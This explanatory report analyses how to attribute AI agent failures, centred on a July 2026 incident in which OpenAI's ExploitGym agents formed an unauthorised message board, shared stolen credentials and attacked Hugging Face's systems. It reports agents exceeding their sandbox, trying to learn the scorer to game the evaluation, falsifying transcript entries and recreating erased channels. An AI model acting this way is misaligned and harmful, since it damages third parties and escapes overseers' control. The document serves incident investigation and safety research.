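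This comparison probably underrates the models that read the transcripts. The loss at a step compares the agent's action with what the same agent usually does there. If the agent nearly always makes a certain mistake at that point, its chance of success is already low, so the measured loss from the mistake is close to zero, even though correcting it might rescue the run. This resembles pre-emption, with the same agent as the backup cause. The experiment tested single agents writing code, so the figures may differ for groups.

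Another weakness of transcripts is that an agent's account of its own reasoning can differ from what drove the action, as Chaduvula and colleagues point out. The refund checker might write that it had applied the policy when it had relied on the note. An engineer who read only that account would look for the fault in the policy.

Replay can test this by changing the note, but it costs far more. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run, and they could reconstruct only 74% of the runs they tried. They needed so many because agents' behaviour is random. If the true chance of success at some point is 50%, eight continuations estimate it with a standard error of:

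√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.18

That is 18 percentage points, and it takes 32 continuations to halve it.

Randomness also makes it harder to locate a cause. Rerunning one step and letting the agent continue also changes every later step, so an early step that doesn't matter can appear to have an effect. To address this, Shah looks for the last step at which rerunning it still clearly changes the outcome. His method doesn't cover tools with real side effects, so the refund engineers would need a simulated payment tool.

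A replay may also fail to reproduce the run it is meant to explain. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and restored five copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the random number generator's current position, and including it made all 24 match. The final scores were the same throughout and no language model took part, so it is unknown how much such differences would matter with real agents. Still, engineers should compare a replay with the original run before relying on it.

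Transcripts remain useful for deciding what to replay. Ten possible changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, which is too many to try, but an engineer reading the refund transcripts would quickly suspect the note about opened goods. Replays can then show whether the note mattered and why.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest several ways to change an agent's history for this purpose, including keeping the text the same but changing its apparent source. They cite a study in which models openly corrected wrong claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when identical words appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory instead of the model's own reasoning. The refund engineers could similarly label the note as one worker's opinion instead of a ruling. If the checker then stopped following it, the explanation would have to include how the harness had presented the note, which is neither an agent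 nor a step.

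## One incident explained with different units

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on August 26. One is OpenAI's technical account. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for severe risks, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a research organisation.

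The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can attack a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them isolated from one another. From July 8, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from July 11 to July 13. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

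### One agent and its reasons

If we ask why a particular agent joined the attack instead of keeping to its task, the unit is that agent instance. The evidence is its transcript, including its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons, sometimes several per agent, in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

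| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer is the program that decides whether an agent has passed. Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One of them continued anyway, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This reasoning explains the agent's decision, but it refers to a task that OpenAI had set and to what hundreds of other agents were doing. We need a larger unit to explain either the task or the other agents' behaviour.

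One agent declined to take part. In the investigators' paraphrase, it wrote that this was malicious activity it should avoid. Another kept using stolen credentials but held back from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. So finding the board didn't fully determine what an agent did. The transcripts don't show why one agent declined when others with similar doubts went ahead, and the difference may have been chance. Engineers could test this by restarting the first agent many times from the point where it noticed the attack and counting how often it declines.

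An agent instance has fairly strong causal unity, because what it has already read and written affects each new step. Its inputs and outputs are also clear, since the transcript records nearly all of them. But the test system sometimes reset an agent to an earlier state while its messages stayed on the board, and one agent later found messages it didn't remember sending.

The obvious intervention is to change the agent's instructions or harness. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. These experiments, which OpenAI calls preliminary, changed the harness and prompt together. Another intervention is to give agents an easy way to report problems. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting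 a person, and none did, partly because they saw no easy way to.

### Whose motive was it?

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", not by stealing answers, while OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. The accounts may differ less than they seem to, because at least 86 of the agents in the table (97 + 89 − 100) had both kinds of reason. The same model also labelled each agent's main motive, which was understanding the evaluation for about 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators thought these motives were often hard to tell apart, and they didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

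They ascribe the motive to the attack as a whole, but their evidence comes from individual agents' reasoning. That is reasonable if they mean that most participants had this motive. Showing that the group had a motive of its own, as List and Pettit's group agents do, would take more evidence. The board did have shared projects to learn about the scorer, and agents often joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help them. But members also had different hopes. The main coordinator of the earlier projects hoped that Hugging Face might be running the programs that the agents had to attack, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no sign of this.

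Hundreds of agents sharing the same credentials could easily look like one to the company under attack. In July, for example, Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, thought "the agent" wasn't trying to break things.

### The group on the board

The group is the better unit for explaining why hundreds of agents joined the same attack within hours. According to Wijk and colleagues, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported an early success and another confirmed it.

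Agents that share a model may act alike without affecting one another. Two agents on the board apparently had the idea of a personal mailbox independently, about five hours apart. A later agent inspected an existing mailbox, wrote that it would adopt the convention, and made its own. Only the later agent's mailbox is evidence of influence. The evidence of influence is much stronger for the attack, because one agent found working credentials and posted them for the others to use.

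The agents also divided the work. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so others could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They didn't test this, but some of the experiments clearly needed a group, because the agent that ran them would have stopped before the results came in.

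Much of this effort rested on the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. The belief passed to newcomers through shared messages, as the refund worker's misreading did. But agents could also get it from the published paper on ExploitGym, so removing the messages might not have removed the belief.

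The group's causal unity was strong but brief. At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped running at once, and all eleven main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Activity then fell sharply, well before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. This suggests the attack depended on the agents that had stopped, although the others may also have become less active because they had learned little about the scorer.

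The group's inputs and outputs are harder to list than a single agent's. The investigators had 1.2 million entries from the board, mostly fragments of files, but the agents exchanged some files elsewhere and had access to the open internet. The investigators can trace much of what happened from these records, but can't use them to predict what another group would do.

One intervention would be to remove the board. OpenAI had already done this once, on July 6, when it erased an earlier board that agents had been using while it repaired an internal service. Agents created new ones within about two days. In the refund week, a nightly wipe prevented most of the errors because the workers rarely misread the rule again. Here, erasing the board did not remove whatever had led agents to set one up.

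### The model and its training

If the unit of analysis is the model, its training could explain why agents with no contact kept looking for ways to communicate. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI later reviewed the model's training records and found that training had sometimes rewarded it for getting round a task's limits and for using improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, became much more common.

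These records support the view that training contributed, but they don't show how much. OpenAI says only that training "likely" made the idea of a message board more evident. A stronger test would be to train a version of the model without the rewarded episodes and compare its behaviour with the original's.

The fact that 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model is weaker evidence than it looks. If about 95% of all the agents OpenAI launched ran on that model, they were no more likely to take part than agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined, so an agent didn't need the research model's particular training to take part once a board existed.

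The model is a clear unit with well-defined inputs and outputs, though agents don't form a group just because they run on the same model. Its history is harder to separate from that of earlier groups. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note asking others to upload a file it needed. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and an early message board developed. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up a board in July had been trained while the earlier one was available, so groups in May may have influenced the model that produced the group in July.

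OpenAI could change the training or withdraw the model. It stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. But withdrawing one model may not be enough, because on July 19 agents running on a different internal model had found and used material that the earlier agents left behind.

### The organisation that ran the test

Explaining why the evaluation contained impossible tasks, or why nobody stopped it in time, requires studying OpenAI rather than the agents or their model. OpenAI chose the tasks, the agents' budgets, the safeguards and the supervision. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

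The tasks clearly mattered. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. If these are percentages of distinct tasks, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Running time may explain some of this difference, since hard tasks can keep agents running longer, and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the board. But OpenAI also controlled the time limits.

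It also had several warnings:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On July 4, the agents' activity made an internal service fail. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI paused some evaluations and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.
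- On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI connected its own agents with the attack on July 20, a week after it had ended.

OpenAI says that, in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the board or the significance of the agents' communication. In terms of the control structures discussed earlier, some feedback reached the responders but not their leaders.

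Summaries of the incident can use different units. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the research model mainly drove it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Both can be right, because the first is about which agents did most of the hacking and the second is about why they could continue. Blaming the model is more convenient for OpenAI, but its own report provides most of the evidence about the missed warnings.

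The organisation is less causally unified than a single agent. Its staff, monitoring tools and evaluations affected one another, but the incident happened partly because information didn't get from one group of staff to another. The organisation's inputs and outputs are also unclear. OpenAI's report lists alerts and decisions, but gives much less detail about what each person knew when deciding.

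This explanation suggests removing impossible tasks, stopping a run when agents communicate without permission, and making sure warnings reach someone who can act. OpenAI says it is centralising incident response and expanding monitoring of agents' reasoning. Stopping the run on June 27 might only have delayed the attack, since agents resumed their unauthorised communication soon after the July pause.

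### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions about the models involved, the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. Most of these questions are about single agents or the group. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well safeguards worked or how OpenAI handled the incident. One researcher suggested that agents might have followed requests on the board because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate, but the investigators couldn't pursue this. The evidence about the model's training and the organisation therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which could also redact non-public information from the investigators' report.

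The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It made mistakes that they sometimes didn't notice for a while, and it often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, which would make the group look like a better unit of analysis than it was. They also couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them, since agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though the cases they found were small tests.

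### METR's call for root-cause investigations

METR had proposed such investigations on July 28. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The proposal's questions cover all four units, but the August investigation answered only some of them.

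| Unit | What METR wants investigators to ask | What the August investigation covered |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | How did its reasoning develop? Did it try to deceive people? Would it have done something worse? | The first two questions |
| Group | Did different instances collude? | Yes, in detail |
| Model | Which models took part? Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? | Only which models took part |
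| Organisation | Which safeguards were active? Would the planned fixes address the causes? | Some of the safeguards that were off, but not the fixes |

The questions about the organisation are the narrowest. They cover its safeguards and fixes, but not who knew about the warnings or why the June run continued. METR does want investigators to be able to interview staff, which would help answer both of these.

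It also recommends letting them run the models involved, search the training data and read complete transcripts. For deeper investigations, it recommends ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model behaves. These would test the training-based explanation more directly than OpenAI's review of past records.

### With and without the board

The evidence can't show whether the same agents would have attacked Hugging Face without the board. Most of the transcripts OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues came from a search for agents that had used the board, so the investigators had no comparable set of agents that had never found it. Many agents were already trying to cheat before they found the board. In May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training used someone's exposed credentials to look for a file on Hugging Face, apparently without help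 from other agents. A lone agent could therefore misuse credentials, but that doesn't mean hundreds of isolated agents would have, or that any of them would have got as far as the group did.

To find out, researchers could rerun the same tasks in a sealed environment, with and without a board, and compare how often agents try to attack outside systems. They could then repeat both versions with the impossible tasks removed, and with a model that had different training. If agents without a board rarely attacked, that would support a group-level explanation. If they attacked about as often as agents with one, the model or the tasks would explain more. The effects could also depend on one another, as the effects of the two changes to the refund firm's notes did.

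Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model, and OpenAI says its own researchers no longer have access to it. But OpenAI has kept copies in restricted storage, so it could still allow this experiment.
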